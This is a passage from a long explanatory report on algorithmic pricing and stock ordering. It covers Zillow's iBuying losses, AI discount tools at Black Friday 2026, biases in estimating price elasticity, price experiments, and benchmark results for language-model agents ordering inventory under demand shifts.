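| Gross margin | −20.0% | 8.9% |

Opendoor bought over 50% more homes than Zillow and still made a gross profit, so using an algorithm was not enough to cause losses on Zillow's scale. The two companies' results must have differed because of how their models worked, how managers used them, or which homes they bought and when.

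However, the gap in gross margin comes mostly from Zillow's write-down of unsold homes. Without it, Zillow's margin would have been about 5.7%, only three percentage points below Opendoor's. *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021), an analysis published that month, divided each company's profit or loss by the number of homes it sold. Opendoor's result per home improved in 2021, while Zillow's worsened even without the write-down.

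The slowdown hurt the whole industry. Opendoor's gross margin had been 13.4% a quarter earlier. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and resold fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter, and that in several cities the typical home sold at a loss. These figures include Zillow's own homes, but they suggest that a shared market shock caused some of Zillow's losses and that its own decisions caused the rest.

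Opendoor stayed in the business and faced a sharper downturn in 2022. By that summer, price growth was slowing across the country and homes were taking longer to sell, as Zillow (2022) told its shareholders. Opendoor reported a net loss of about $930 million for the third quarter, including roughly $570 million of write-downs on its homes. Its better results in 2021 therefore didn't mean that its pricing could withstand a larger shift. Zillow had sold its remaining homes by then. Zillow's *Form 10-Q* (2022) reports a loss of only $13 million from discontinued operations in the first nine months of 2022, although earlier write-downs had already moved much of the loss on those homes into 2021.

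## Price-setting software at Black Friday 2026

Many retailers now use learned tools to decide what to charge. In November 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that brands including Gap and Under Armour use AI tools to manage stock, recommend prices and choose discounts. The tools often recommend smaller discounts. Kapnova, a pricing-software company, said its tools had recommended that a large beauty brand offer 30% off a skincare product on Black Friday instead of the planned 40%. First Insight, whose customers include Under Armour, described a similar change to a buy-one-get-one promotion, from 50% off to 40%.

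Whether such advice is right depends on how many sales the smaller discount loses. Suppose the skincare product lists for $100 and costs the brand $30. The brand earns $30 a unit at 40% off and $40 at 30% off, so the smaller discount is more profitable if it loses less than a quarter of sales. Neither company gave sales figures. Reuters relied mainly on interviews with five companies that sell these tools, and more than a dozen brands did not respond to it. Gap said only that it uses such software to make better-informed markdown decisions.

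### Discounts in the 2026 season

The average online discount on Black Friday was 30% worldwide, three percentage points more than in 2025, according to data from the software company Salesforce in Moneycab's *Salesforce* (2026). US Cyber Monday deals were also slightly stronger than a year earlier, with discounts of up to 32% on electronics and 25% on clothing, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

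These averages combine retailers that use pricing tools with retailers that don't, so they don't refute the software companies' claims. Kapnova also compared its advice with the brand's plan, not with the previous year's discount. A brand that offered 25% off in 2025 and planned 40% for 2026 could follow the advice and still discount more than it did in 2025. In sportswear, the share of products on sale rose over the past year while the average discount fell, according to data in The Straits Times. The typical discount on a sports bra, for example, went from 36% to 32%. This pattern would fit more selective discounting, but the data don't show whether software caused it.

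The season also tested forecasts only mildly. Americans spent $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, about 3% more than Adobe had predicted. Sales of individual products may have differed much more from their forecasts, but no retailer or software company appears to have published product-level comparisons.

### How the software estimates demand at each price

A pricing tool has to estimate how many units customers would buy at each price it might charge. A common starting point is the demand curve

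q = A × p^η

where q is the number of units sold, p is the price and A is the general level of demand. The exponent η is the price elasticity, roughly the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −2, a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 2%. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope η, which software can fit to past prices and sales.

The tool then calculates the profit at each possible price, which is the margin per unit multiplied by expected sales or available stock, whichever is smaller. It recommends the most profitable price. Modern tools use more flexible curves and add inputs such as competitors' prices and the weather, but most still learn the effect of price largely from past price changes.

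A peak raises A and may also change η. A demand forecasting model can predict sales at the usual Christmas discount without estimating how many of those sales the discount caused. A pricing tool needs that estimate because it has to predict sales at discounts the retailer has never tried at Christmas.

### When the discount and the season coincide

Retailers usually discount most when demand is high anyway. Caila Schwartz of Salesforce said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* that discounts largely disappear on the Tuesday after Cyber Monday. Adobe expects discounts to peak at only 10% to 15% during December. Prices therefore fall at almost the same time as seasonal demand rises, so retailers can't tell from sales records how much each contributed to sales.

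The table gives invented figures for one store selling a product that costs the retailer $40. The retailer has always charged full price in ordinary weeks and offered 30% off in the peak week, so it has observed only the outcomes in the first and last rows.

| Week | Price | Units sold | Profit | In the retailer's records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $100 | 100 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary | $70 | 150 | $4,500 | No |
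| Peak | $100 | 200 | $12,000 | No |
| Peak | $70 | 300 | $9,000 | Yes |

The discount increases sales by half, and the season doubles them. Software that compares the two recorded rows and ignores the season will estimate that the discount triples sales, which gives an elasticity of −3.1 instead of the true −1.1. For the next peak week, it will predict sales of only 100 at full price, for a profit of $6,000, and recommend the discount because that earns $9,000. The discount actually reduces the store's profit by $3,000. If the retailer follows the recommendation, it will collect another year of the same misleading data.

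Adding a marker for the peak week does not solve the problem, because the marker and the discount always appear together. If sales triple that week, the records are perfectly consistent with the season alone tripling them, the discount alone tripling them, or the season doubling them and the discount raising the result by half.

Software that used the last explanation would recommend full price, which is right in this example. But it would also predict sales of 300 instead of 200, and the store would order 100 units too many. Advice to offer smaller discounts is therefore not evidence that a tool has correctly separated the effects of price and season.

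Clearance sales cause the opposite error. Suppose a product's sales at full price fall from 100 a week to 60, and the retailer responds with a 30% discount that raises them to 90. A simple comparison of the original 100 sales with the 90 at the lower price suggests that the discount reduced demand.

### A grocery experiment with random prices

Random price changes can show how large such errors are, because they are unrelated to the season. *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) analyses a 35-week experiment at a grocery chain in the US Midwest. Starting in July 2019, a pricing company reviewed the prices of products such as cheese, pasta and sweets in 82 stores every week. It either kept each price or multiplied it by a random number, typically between 0.8 and 1.2. This produced 389,890 random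 prices for 409 products. Another 34 stores set their prices as usual.

During the experiment, ordinary price changes in the 34 stores gave an average elasticity of −1.97, while random changes in the 82 test stores gave −0.34. A 10% price cut would raise sales by about 23% according to the first estimate and by less than 4% according to the second. Differences between the stores don't explain the gap, since the estimate for the test stores was −2.05 before the experiment. Accounting for promotions narrowed the gap, with estimates of −1.08 and −0.32. Bray and colleagues tried several other standard corrections, such as using only price changes linked to wholesale costs, but none reliably closed it.

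An error of this size could reverse the skincare decision. At an elasticity of −1.97, reducing the discount from 40% to 30% would lose about 26% of sales, slightly more than the brand's limit of a quarter. At −0.34, it would lose about 5%. Skincare buyers may respond quite differently from grocery shoppers, but the advice can depend heavily on the data behind the estimate.

The experimental figure is disputed. In The Unjournal's public reviews of the paper, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, Lars Roemheld calculates that a grocer facing an elasticity of −0.34 could raise prices by 20% and increase its revenue by about 12%. Its net profit margin might then rise from the usual 2% or 3% to as much as 15%. It is hard to believe that a chain would pass up that much profit.

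Roemheld suggests that shoppers may not have noticed the test prices. Temporary promotions, which often come with signs and advertising, accounted for 93% of the chain's ordinary price changes. Stockouts could also have hidden some of the extra demand at low prices. A second, anonymous reviewer argues that the elasticity may differ between price levels, in which case the two estimates need not match. The researchers have since changed "cannot" in their title to "does not".

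Shoppers seem to respond less to a change in the regular price than to a temporary cut. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) cites a 1994 supermarket study in which a 10% price change altered sales by only 3%, and treats the response to temporary cuts as several times larger. Part of the gap in the grocery experiment may therefore reflect a real difference between advertised discounts and unadvertised price changes. Black Friday discounts are among the most heavily advertised, so −0.34 probably understates their effect.

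### Holiday shoppers and rival discounts

An elasticity that is correct for ordinary weeks may be wrong at the peak. In the table, the discount increases sales by half in both seasons. If bargain hunters made up more of the peak week's customers, the discount might double sales from 200 to 400. The store would then earn $12,000 with or without the discount, and any stronger response would make the discount worthwhile.

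Some holiday sales also replace later ones. Adobe reported that online sales of personal hygiene products on Cyber Monday were 320% above their October average, which suggests that many shoppers were stocking up. If 60 of the 300 customers who bought at $70 in the table would otherwise have paid $100 in January, the store loses $3,600 of profit that month, and a tool that evaluates only the peak week will not count this loss.

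Competitors change their prices at the same time. If rivals discount more heavily than usual, the store's peak sales might fall from 200 units to 120 at full price, but only from 300 to 260 with the discount. The discount would then earn $7,800 and full price $7,200, the reverse of the result in the table.

Pricing tools often use competitors' prices, but a retailer usually plans its Black Friday offers before it knows what its rivals will do. Rivals' prices from earlier in November may be a poor guide to their Black Friday offers. Adobe's Vivek Pandya said that many US retailers had saved their larger markdowns for Black Friday itself, according to Fakti.bg's *U.S. Black Friday online sales reach $13.1 billion* (2026).

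Retailers can compare one peak week with another instead of with an ordinary week. Digiday's *Amid economic pressure, brands usher in Black Friday by trimming deals* (2025) reports that the pyjama brand Petite Plume raised its usual Black Friday discount from 20% to 25% in 2024, then returned to 20% in 2025 because sales had not risen enough. This comparison is better, but it still mixes the effect of the discount with the effects of everything else that changed from one year to the next.

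For a product with a list price of $100 and a cost of $40, the larger discount has to increase sales by 14% to pay for itself. Suppose the discount alone would increase sales by 15%, but demand is 10% lower that year. Sales rise by only 3.5%, and the retailer wrongly concludes that the discount failed.

### How a system can spoil its own data

A pricing system affects the data it will learn from next. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies how this can make decisions worse over time. Its main example is an airline deciding how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers, but the same can happen in a shop.

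Suppose a shop has 100 coats each winter. It sells some for $70 in a November sale and holds back the rest for December, when the price is $100. Any coats left after that are worthless. The shop has 100 customers:

- 20 will pay only $70, and they arrive first in the sale.
- 40 would pay $100 but will take the sale price if they can get it.
- 40 shop only in December and will pay $100.

The best plan is to sell 20 coats in the sale and hold back 80, for revenue of $9,400.

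The software uses Littlewood's rule, the airlines' version of the newsvendor formula, to decide how many coats to hold back. One coat too few in December costs the shop $30 and one too many costs $70, so the software holds back the 30th percentile of full-price demand. If it takes last year's full-price sales as the mean and about a fifth of that as the standard deviation, the 30th percentile is about 90% of last year's full-price sales.

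| Year | Held back | Sold at $70 | Sold at $100 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 | $9,400 |
| 2 | 72 | 28 | 72 | $9,160 |
| 3 | 65 | 35 | 65 | $8,950 |

In year 2, the shop puts eight more coats in the sale, and eight customers who would have paid $100 buy them for $70. Full-price sales fall to 72, so the software lowers its estimate of demand. It then holds back only 65 coats in year 3, and full-price sales fall again. The decline stops when all 40 flexible customers buy in the sale. By then, revenue has dropped to $8,200.

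The customers' preferences never change, so the software causes the apparent fall in demand. Correcting for censored demand would not help, because every customer gets a coat. The software wrongly treats full-price demand as fixed, when it depends on how many coats the shop offers at a discount.

Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated this in an earlier conference paper with the same title, using a flight with 100 seats and a discounted ticket that cost 70% of the full fare. The best policy reserved 95 seats for full-fare passengers. Without updates, the airline's incorrect model would have reserved 70. When the airline kept updating the model with its own sales, the number of reserved seats fell to the worst possible level, a worse result than keeping the wrong model unchanged. More frequent updates would have made the number fall faster.

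These mathematical and simulated results don't show how often retailers have the problem. The reported advice to offer smaller discounts goes in the opposite direction, so there is no sign that those tools are in such a spiral.

### What price experiments cost

Random prices help because they separate the effect of price from the effects of the season and the retailer's own habits. The retailer in the first table could choose half its stores at random and charge full price there in the peak week. Those stores would sell 200 units each, and the discounted stores would sell 300 each. The season would be the same for all the stores, so the retailer could see that the discount raises sales by only 50%.

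The cost of an experiment is the profit lost by charging the wrong price in some stores. With 100 stores, the 50 that kept the discount would earn $150,000 less in total than they would at full price. The retailer's normal practice of discounting in every store would cost $300,000 each year, so the experiment is cheaper. If the discount were the right price, the experiment would instead earn less than the normal practice.

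Randomising products instead of stores can give the wrong answer when the products compete. Suppose a shop sells two similar jumpers at $50, and 100 customers buy each one. As a test, it raises the price of one to $55. Some customers switch, and it sells 80 of the more expensive jumper and 115 of the cheaper one. The higher price appears to earn less, $4,400 against $5,750. But if the shop raised both prices, it might sell 95 of each and earn $5,225 per jumper, more than the original $5,000. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) calculates that this can happen on Airbnb. If listings there are slightly too cheap and customers switch easily between them, a standard experiment will suggest lowering the price further.

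Pricing results from one place may not apply elsewhere. *Do We Exploit all Information for Counterfactual Analysis?* (2020) describes a retail chain that randomised price changes of 5% to 20% for five products. The best price differed widely between towns, and in some towns the effect was too uncertain to measure.

Experiments also go out of date as demand changes. Keskin and Zeevi, in *Chasing Demand*, study a seller whose demand in each period is

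D = α + β × p + noise

where both α, the level of demand, and β, the response to price, can change without warning. In one of their policies, the seller charges two test prices once every n periods and otherwise charges the price that looks best. It estimates demand only from tests in the last n² periods. Leaving out constants, the revenue lost over T periods has three parts:

- Testing costs about T/n, because the seller runs that many pairs of tests.
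- Noise also costs about T/n. The seller has about n pairs of recent tests, so its squared error is about 1/n, and a small pricing error loses revenue in proportion to its square.
- Changes in demand cost about n², because each one distorts the estimates for up to n² periods. This assumes that the total amount of change is fixed.

Testing more often reduces the loss from outdated data but increases the loss from testing. The two balance when n is about T^(1/3), and the total loss then grows as T^(2/3). Keskin and Zeevi prove that no policy can guarantee slower growth. The average loss per period shrinks, but halving it takes eight times as many periods. With 1,000 periods and the smallest constant they allow, the seller tests in two of every 20 periods and discards results after 400 periods.

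In this theory, sellers lose less from sudden changes than from gradual ones, because they can detect a large jump and discard their old data, while a slow change can go unnoticed for a long time. But the theory describes losses over many periods, and the main US holiday sale lasts five days. An online shop that changes its prices every hour has 120 periods to learn from, while a chain that changes them once a week has one. Testing prices in October gives sellers more time, but customers may respond differently in October than during the sale.

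An experiment could also test the software's own recommendations. From September 2019, the pricing company in the grocery experiment set what it expected to be the most profitable prices in 50 of the 82 stores, chosen at random for each product category. Bray and colleagues left those prices out of their analysis because they didn't know how the company had calculated them, so their paper doesn't show whether the software increased profits.

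A retailer may not be able to experiment with prices during a demand shock. The grocery chain's test ended in March 2020, when emergency laws against price gouging froze its prices at the start of the pandemic.

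## Language models ordering stock in tests with demand shifts

Baek and colleagues tested their language-model agents on InventoryBench, a benchmark they built to measure how well such agents order stock when demand shifts or deliveries go missing. Agents that worked with a simple ordering rule usually handled a lasting change in demand better than the rule alone, but they also reacted to changes that hadn't happened. A later system with no language model in its weekly decisions scored higher than all of them.

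### Four ways to combine a rule and a model

InventoryBench contains 1,320 test cases, each following one product for about a year. In 720 cases, demand follows one of ten artificial patterns, such as sudden jumps, trends, seasonal cycles and temporary surges. The other 600 use H&M's weekly sales of 200 fashion products in 2019. Orders arrive immediately in a third of the cases and after four weeks in another third. In the rest, each order takes one, two or three weeks or never arrives. The critical ratio is 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95. The agent starts with no stock and five weeks of past demand data. It only orders stock, whereas agents in some longer simulations also set prices and manage cash.

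Baek and colleagues compared four arrangements. These scores are for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Arrangement | How it sets the order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | A capped base-stock rule uses the mean and standard deviation of all demand so far | 0.445 |
| Model alone | The language model chooses the order | 0.494 |
| Model overrides rule | The language model sees the rule's recommendation and can change it | 0.538 |
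| Rule uses model's estimates | The language model estimates demand and lead time, and the rule calculates the order | 0.501 |

The score for each case is

(profit on sales − storage costs) / (profit from selling every unit customers want)

and negative results count as zero. The margin of error is just under 0.02, so the difference between 0.494 and 0.501 may be due to chance. The best arrangement scored 0.514 with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.461 with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

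Counting losses as zero stops a few disasters from dominating the average, but it also gives an agent that loses ten times the possible profit the same score as one that barely fails to break even. The averages therefore can't show runaway orders like those in the earthquake test.

### The effect of missing deliveries

*SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the scores from the published results for each case. Combining its figures for artificial and real demand gives Gemini 3 Flash's scores by type of delivery.

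| Delivery | Rule alone | Model alone | Model overrides rule | Rule uses model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.820 |
| After four weeks | 0.429 | 0.346 | 0.434 | 0.442 |
| Random, with lost orders | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.241 |

Baek and colleagues' text gives 0.218 for the last figure, but only 0.241 fits the overall score of 0.501.

About three in ten orders in the random cases never arrive. The rule keeps counting them as stock on the way, so its inventory position stays too high and it orders too little. For one H&M strap top, the rule counted 936 units on order and recommended buying none. The language model wrote off three of the orders because they were at least four weeks old, reduced the count to 390 and ordered 210 units.

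The model alone beats the rule overall only because of these cases. When lead times are fixed, the rule averages 0.59 and the model alone 0.57. A retailer could fix much of this fault without a language model by removing long-overdue orders from the inventory position.

### Scores by demand pattern

The next table leaves out the random deliveries, so its differences come mainly from how each arrangement handles demand.

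| Demand | Rule alone | Model alone | Model overrides rule | Rule uses model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Lasting jump | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Lasting drop | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
| Rising trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
| Falling trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.657 |
| Temporary surge or dip | 0.651 | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.668 |
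| Seasonal cycle | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.644 | 0.661 |
| H&M products | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.537 |

The model's estimates helped most with trends and lasting drops, but the rule is easy to beat on these patterns because it gives all past demand equal weight. If demand is 100 for 20 weeks and then 200 for five, the rule forecasts 120, while a four-week mean would be 200. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that statistical methods can detect such changes, but argue that no single standard method handles all ten patterns.

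Lead times also reduced the benefit. With immediate delivery, the model's estimates raised the rule's score for lasting jumps from 0.85 to 0.90. With a four-week lead time, the rule scored 0.70 with or without them. The estimates raised the score at a critical ratio of 0.95 (0.85 against 0.81) but lowered it at 0.50 (0.50 against 0.57). One likely reason is that a base-stock rule orders too much when customers don't wait for stock, as Alvo and colleagues found. Without the estimates, the rule's outdated, low forecast may have partly offset that error. For temporary surges and dips, the estimates made almost no difference with a four-week lead time.

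The model could also use general knowledge about the H&M products. For example, it expected demand for one swimwear item to be strong in March and weak in November. But Baek and colleagues kept only products that had fairly stable prices and sold in at least 50 of the year's 52 weeks. This excludes many stockouts and deep discounts, so the H&M cases are only a mild test of how the model handles peak events.

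### A jump from 100 to 200

In one artificial case, average demand jumped from 100 to 200 units in period 16. Demand had previously ranged from 46 to 137, and in period 16 it reached 273. The language model wrote that this was either an outlier or the start of a new level. After demand of 170 in the next period, it treated the rise as lasting, raised its forecast to about 220, and saved this assessment as a note for later periods.

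The model was right, and its forecast was only 10% too high after two periods. But the demand data up to then couldn't show that the rise would last. InventoryBench also includes a temporary surge in which demand follows the same distribution until period 25 and then returns to 100. An agent that reacts this quickly to a lasting jump will therefore react just as quickly to the temporary surge.

### False shifts in steady demand

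Reacting this readily also causes errors when mean demand is constant. In another case, demand varied around a constant mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 25. Demand in periods 7 to 9 was 122, 121 and 145. The model treated this as a shift to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for period 10. Actual demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

A value of 145 is only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so values at least that high should occur about twice in 50 periods. The model still kept finding new patterns, lowering its estimate to about 113 in period 12 and recording a downward trend in period 14.

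When demand was steady, delivery was immediate and the critical ratio was 0.50, the rule scored 0.78 and the model alone scored 0.62. With a four-week lead time, the rule scored 0.52 and the model 0.02. A ratio of 0.50 is harsh because, in InventoryBench, it means that storing a unit for one week costs as much as the profit from selling it. At a ratio of 0.95 with immediate delivery, the two scores were almost equal.

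False shifts probably explain only part of the gap, because the model alone also tended to overstock whatever the relative costs of leftover stock and shortages. Across all cases, it had stock left over in 74% of periods at a critical ratio of 0.50 and 76% at 0.95, while the rule's share rose from 47% to 60%. Letting the rule calculate the order from the model's estimates limits both faults, and this arrangement scored 0.77 in the steady case where the model alone scored 0.62.

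The instructions may also encourage false alarms, because they tell the model to override the rule when it detects a change in demand. However, they tell it to record only lasting changes supported by evidence.

### People who can overrule the model

Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people ordered swimwear, a blazer and trousers, using H&M's sales data. Each participant was to use a different mode for each product, in random order.

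| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Person, after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person, after also seeing the model's recommendation and reasons | 0.534 |
| Model, with written advice from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Rule, with no person | 0.376 |
| Model overriding the rule, with no person | 0.482 |

Showing people the model's advice raised their score by 0.068, after adjusting for differences between participants and products. They did best when they made the final decision themselves. Occasional written advice did not appear to improve on the model's own results.

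Participants tended to depart from the model's advice after demand spikes. They ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. A quarter of trouser orders never arrived, and participants ordered more than the model when it did not detect these losses.

An average improvement doesn't prove that anyone gained from working with the model. Weak participants could simply have copied it while strong ones ignored it. Nobody ordered the same product both with and without the model, so Baek and colleagues calculated a minimum share of people who must have benefited:

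share who benefit ≥ F_a(t) − F_b(t)

Here F_a(t) is the share of people for whom both the person and the model would score t or less alone, and F_b(t) is the share who score t or less when working with the model. If F_a(t) is 80% and F_b(t) is 40%, at least 40% of people must have done better with the model than either would have done alone. At the value of t where F_a(t) exceeds F_b(t) by the most, this minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product. The confidence intervals are wide, running from 12% to 81% across the three products.

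This result is better than what company planners usually achieve when they override forecasts. However, participants had the advantage of seeing all demand, including lost sales. The experiment also covered only three products, so it doesn't show how people would do across a whole shop.

### Using the model only in advance

InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* is open to new entries, but the public results include no newer language models. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues listed ten published baselines: the rule alone, and the original three models in three arrangements each. Gemini 3 Flash still had the highest score, 0.538. All three models are smaller, faster versions of their makers' systems, so stronger models might do better.

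SabreAgent, which Liu and colleagues developed at JD.com, scored 0.631. It uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only before operation begins. The model reads each product description and estimates a seasonal pattern for the year. It also proposed ordering rules for unreliable deliveries. An automated program tested these rules on artificial cases, and only one of the 52 proposals contributed to the final system.

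Statistical methods then make every weekly decision. SabreAgent combines several simple forecasts and gives more weight to those that have recently been accurate, so it can adapt to a shift without a language model. When lead times are fixed, it simulates how stock will run down before an order arrives. Unlike a base-stock rule, it doesn't order replacements for sales that the shop has already lost.

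The language model's contributions added only about 0.014 to the system's score, which was 0.618 without them. Seasonal patterns helped on the H&M products, and the new ordering rule helped when deliveries were unreliable. Liu and colleagues also let the language model adjust each week's order in 124 of the cases. This lowered the score by 0.030 for H&M products with a four-week lead time and raised it by 0.010 for those with random deliveries. The other changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

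Liu and colleagues also calculated the best fixed stock target for each case in hindsight. Although these targets never changed, they scored 0.589, more than any of the ten baselines. No retailer could know them in advance, but the result suggests that the agents lost much of their profit by sizing orders badly, not just by reacting slowly to demand.

SabreAgent's lead may partly reflect a close fit to the benchmark. Its developers chose one formula after seeing where the system performed poorly on the test cases. They also designed it around InventoryBench's costs, which cover storage but not the purchase of unsold stock. A retailer that pays for its stock in advance could get different results.

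### Orders that stay close to average demand

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five older language models for mistakes that people make when ordering stock. One is to order close to average demand even when the costs call for more. They measured this with

q = μ + (1 − α) × (q* − μ)

where q is the order, μ is mean demand and q* is the best order. An α of 0 means the order is right, and an α of 1 means it equals the mean, whatever the costs.

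For the jumper in the first newsvendor example, mean demand is 100 and the best order is about 120. GPT-4.1 had an α of about 0.4, equivalent to ordering 112 jumpers. GPT-4o's α was close to 1, equivalent to ordering about 100, and DeepSeek-V3's was about 1.4, equivalent to ordering 92. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias toward the mean. Instructions to reason more carefully reduced the α of another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, from 0.70 to about 0.26.

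The models showed little tendency to chase the previous round's demand, another common human mistake. The tasks differ, which may explain why models in InventoryBench inferred shifts that had not happened. The demand distribution never changes in the newsvendor test, while models in InventoryBench are instructed to look for changes.

### How orders grow along a supply chain

A shop's orders are its supplier's demand, and the supplier places orders of its own. The bullwhip effect is the tendency for small changes in customer demand to become large swings in orders further up the supply chain. Researchers study it with the beer game, a simulation from the mid-20th century. Each week a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory decide how much to order, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

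Suppose customers have been buying 100 units a week and start buying 110. As in the first worked example, each firm forecasts demand as the mean of the last four weeks and aims to have three weeks' forecast demand in stock or on order. Unfilled orders stay open until they are filled, and each firm sees its customer's order immediately. In the first week, the retailer's forecast rises by 2.5 units and its target by 7.5, so it orders 117.5 units: 110 to replace what it sold and 7.5 to reach the new target. The wholesaler sees a larger rise than the retailer did and adds its own adjustment.

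| | Before | Weeks 1 to 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 118 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 131 | 104 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 154 | 85 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 194 | 33 |

Each firm multiplies the initial rise in orders by 1.75, so a 10% increase in customer demand raises production by 94% for four weeks. Production then falls to a third of its original level. The firms' arithmetic is correct, but each treats all the orders it receives as customer demand, although some of them are for a one-time increase in stock.

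Zhao and colleagues measured the effect as the standard deviation of demand at one firm divided by that at the firm below it in the chain. A value above 1 means the swings are growing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the best model in the newsvendor test, which involves a single order, but it had the highest values in the chain of delayed orders, at 19 and 29.

Giving the agents information about the other firms lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's values from 14 and 23 to 4 and 11. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes earlier research showing that sharing stock information also reduces the effect among people without eliminating it. GPT-4o's values fell almost to zero, but only because it began to copy its partners' orders, which isn't necessarily a good policy.

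Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, found that replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini cut the supply chain's total costs by 70%. Their best set-up combined a small reasoning model with shared data, better instructions and limits on orders, and its supply chain costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams.

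But the agents' orders could differ greatly from one run to the next, even when customer demand was identical. The differences were larger closer to the factory and grew over time, because one unusual order changes the stock and backlogs that every later decision depends on. Long and colleagues found that sampling several answers for each decision did not remove this variation. Giving each agent a fixed budget helped because it prevented huge orders after a stockout, much like the cap on a base-stock rule. Further training with reinforcement learning reduced the variation most.

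### Methods that held up when demand changed

In *gym-invmgmt*, Barati and Hu (2026) compared 29 configurations of classical, learned and hybrid methods, plus one language-model baseline, in simulated supply networks. The table gives the average profit of selected methods as a percentage of what an oracle with perfect knowledge of demand would earn. The changing demand includes trends, seasons, sudden shocks and a volatile series of real Walmart sales.

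| Method | Steady demand | Changing demand |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming, with information on future demand | 97% | 99% |
| Stochastic programming, from past demand only | 92% | 61% |
| Base-stock rule, with demand information | 88% | 67% |
| Base-stock rule, from past demand only | 84% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, with demand information | 74% | 77% |
| Base-stock rule with a learned correction and demand information | 87% | 68% |
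| Imitation of an expert, from past demand only | 95% | 33% |
| Language model choosing settings for a fixed rule | 77% | 54% |

Stochastic programming, which plans for many possible futures and recalculates every period, performed best, but only when it received the true average demand for each future period. Without that information, its result under changing demand fell from 99% to 61%. A retailer can estimate that demand closely before a planned sale but not before a shock.

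The reinforcement-learning policy in the table did about as well under changing demand as under steady demand. Barati and Hu had varied the demand pattern at random during its training, so it had already been trained on similar changes. The imitation policy nearly matched the oracle when demand was steady, but its performance fell the most of any method in the table when demand changed. Its training had not prepared it for the situations that trends and shocks created. These figures are averages over only a few scenarios, and most methods' results varied widely from one scenario to another.

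The language-model result is weak evidence about current systems because Barati and Hu used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and ran it only once per 30-period simulation to choose settings for a conventional ordering program. When they had it place orders directly, it ordered too much and often gave answers that the simulator couldn't use.

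## Language-model agents running a shop for months

The agents in InventoryBench ordered one product at a time and could see all the demand for it. Someone running a business for months also has to work out from incomplete evidence why sales or deliveries have changed, and then decide how much to spend on a remedy. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests these two skills separately. Four language models noticed 84% to 88% of hidden problems, usually within a week, yet two of them scored worse on average than a simple rule that ignored every warning sign. Researchers call this difference between recognising a problem and acting well on it the knowing–doing gap.

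### An importer with six hidden problems

In STOCKTAKE, the agent orders one product for a European electronics importer over 26 weeks. It starts with 80 units, and customers normally want about 20 a week. Sea freight through the Suez Canal takes about three weeks and has a base price of $4 a unit. Air freight takes one week, costs $15 a unit, and is limited to 20 units a week. Every unit of unmet demand costs $20, and every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

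Six things can go wrong: demand, the supplier, freight rates, the destination port, product quality and the canal. The agent sees only signs of trouble, such as ships' waiting times or a supplier's delivery record, unless it pays for a report on the canal or its cheapest supplier. Demand averages 26 units a week during a promotion, 30 during a seasonal rise and 14 during a long decline. A promotion and a seasonal rise look alike in their first week.

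The agent's orders don't affect any of these problems, so Deb and Krishnan could set the problems for all 26 weeks in advance and give every agent the same sequence. They chose 50 sequences, leaving out any so easy that they wouldn't distinguish good decisions from bad. In 15 of the 50, a long period of port congestion overlaps with a rise in demand. Another 23 have three or more problems at once, and the remaining 12 have short, separate problems.

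After recognising a problem, an agent still has to decide how much to spend on it. The newsvendor reasoning implies that paying $15 to fly in a unit that might prevent a $20 shortage is worthwhile only if the shortage is more than 75% likely, assuming the unit has no later use. The real threshold is lower because the importer can usually sell the unit later.

### What the fair oracle knows

Many of the tests in earlier sections compared a system with an oracle that knew future demand. A shortfall against such an oracle combines two things, the agent's ignorance of the future and its poor decisions. Deb and Krishnan's oracle receives only the weekly data that the agent receives, so it never sees the hidden problems or the future. Each week it does the following:

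1. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible state of the six factors.
2. It simulates about 200 possible futures from those probabilities.
3. It compares a small set of orders and remedies across those futures and chooses the cheapest.

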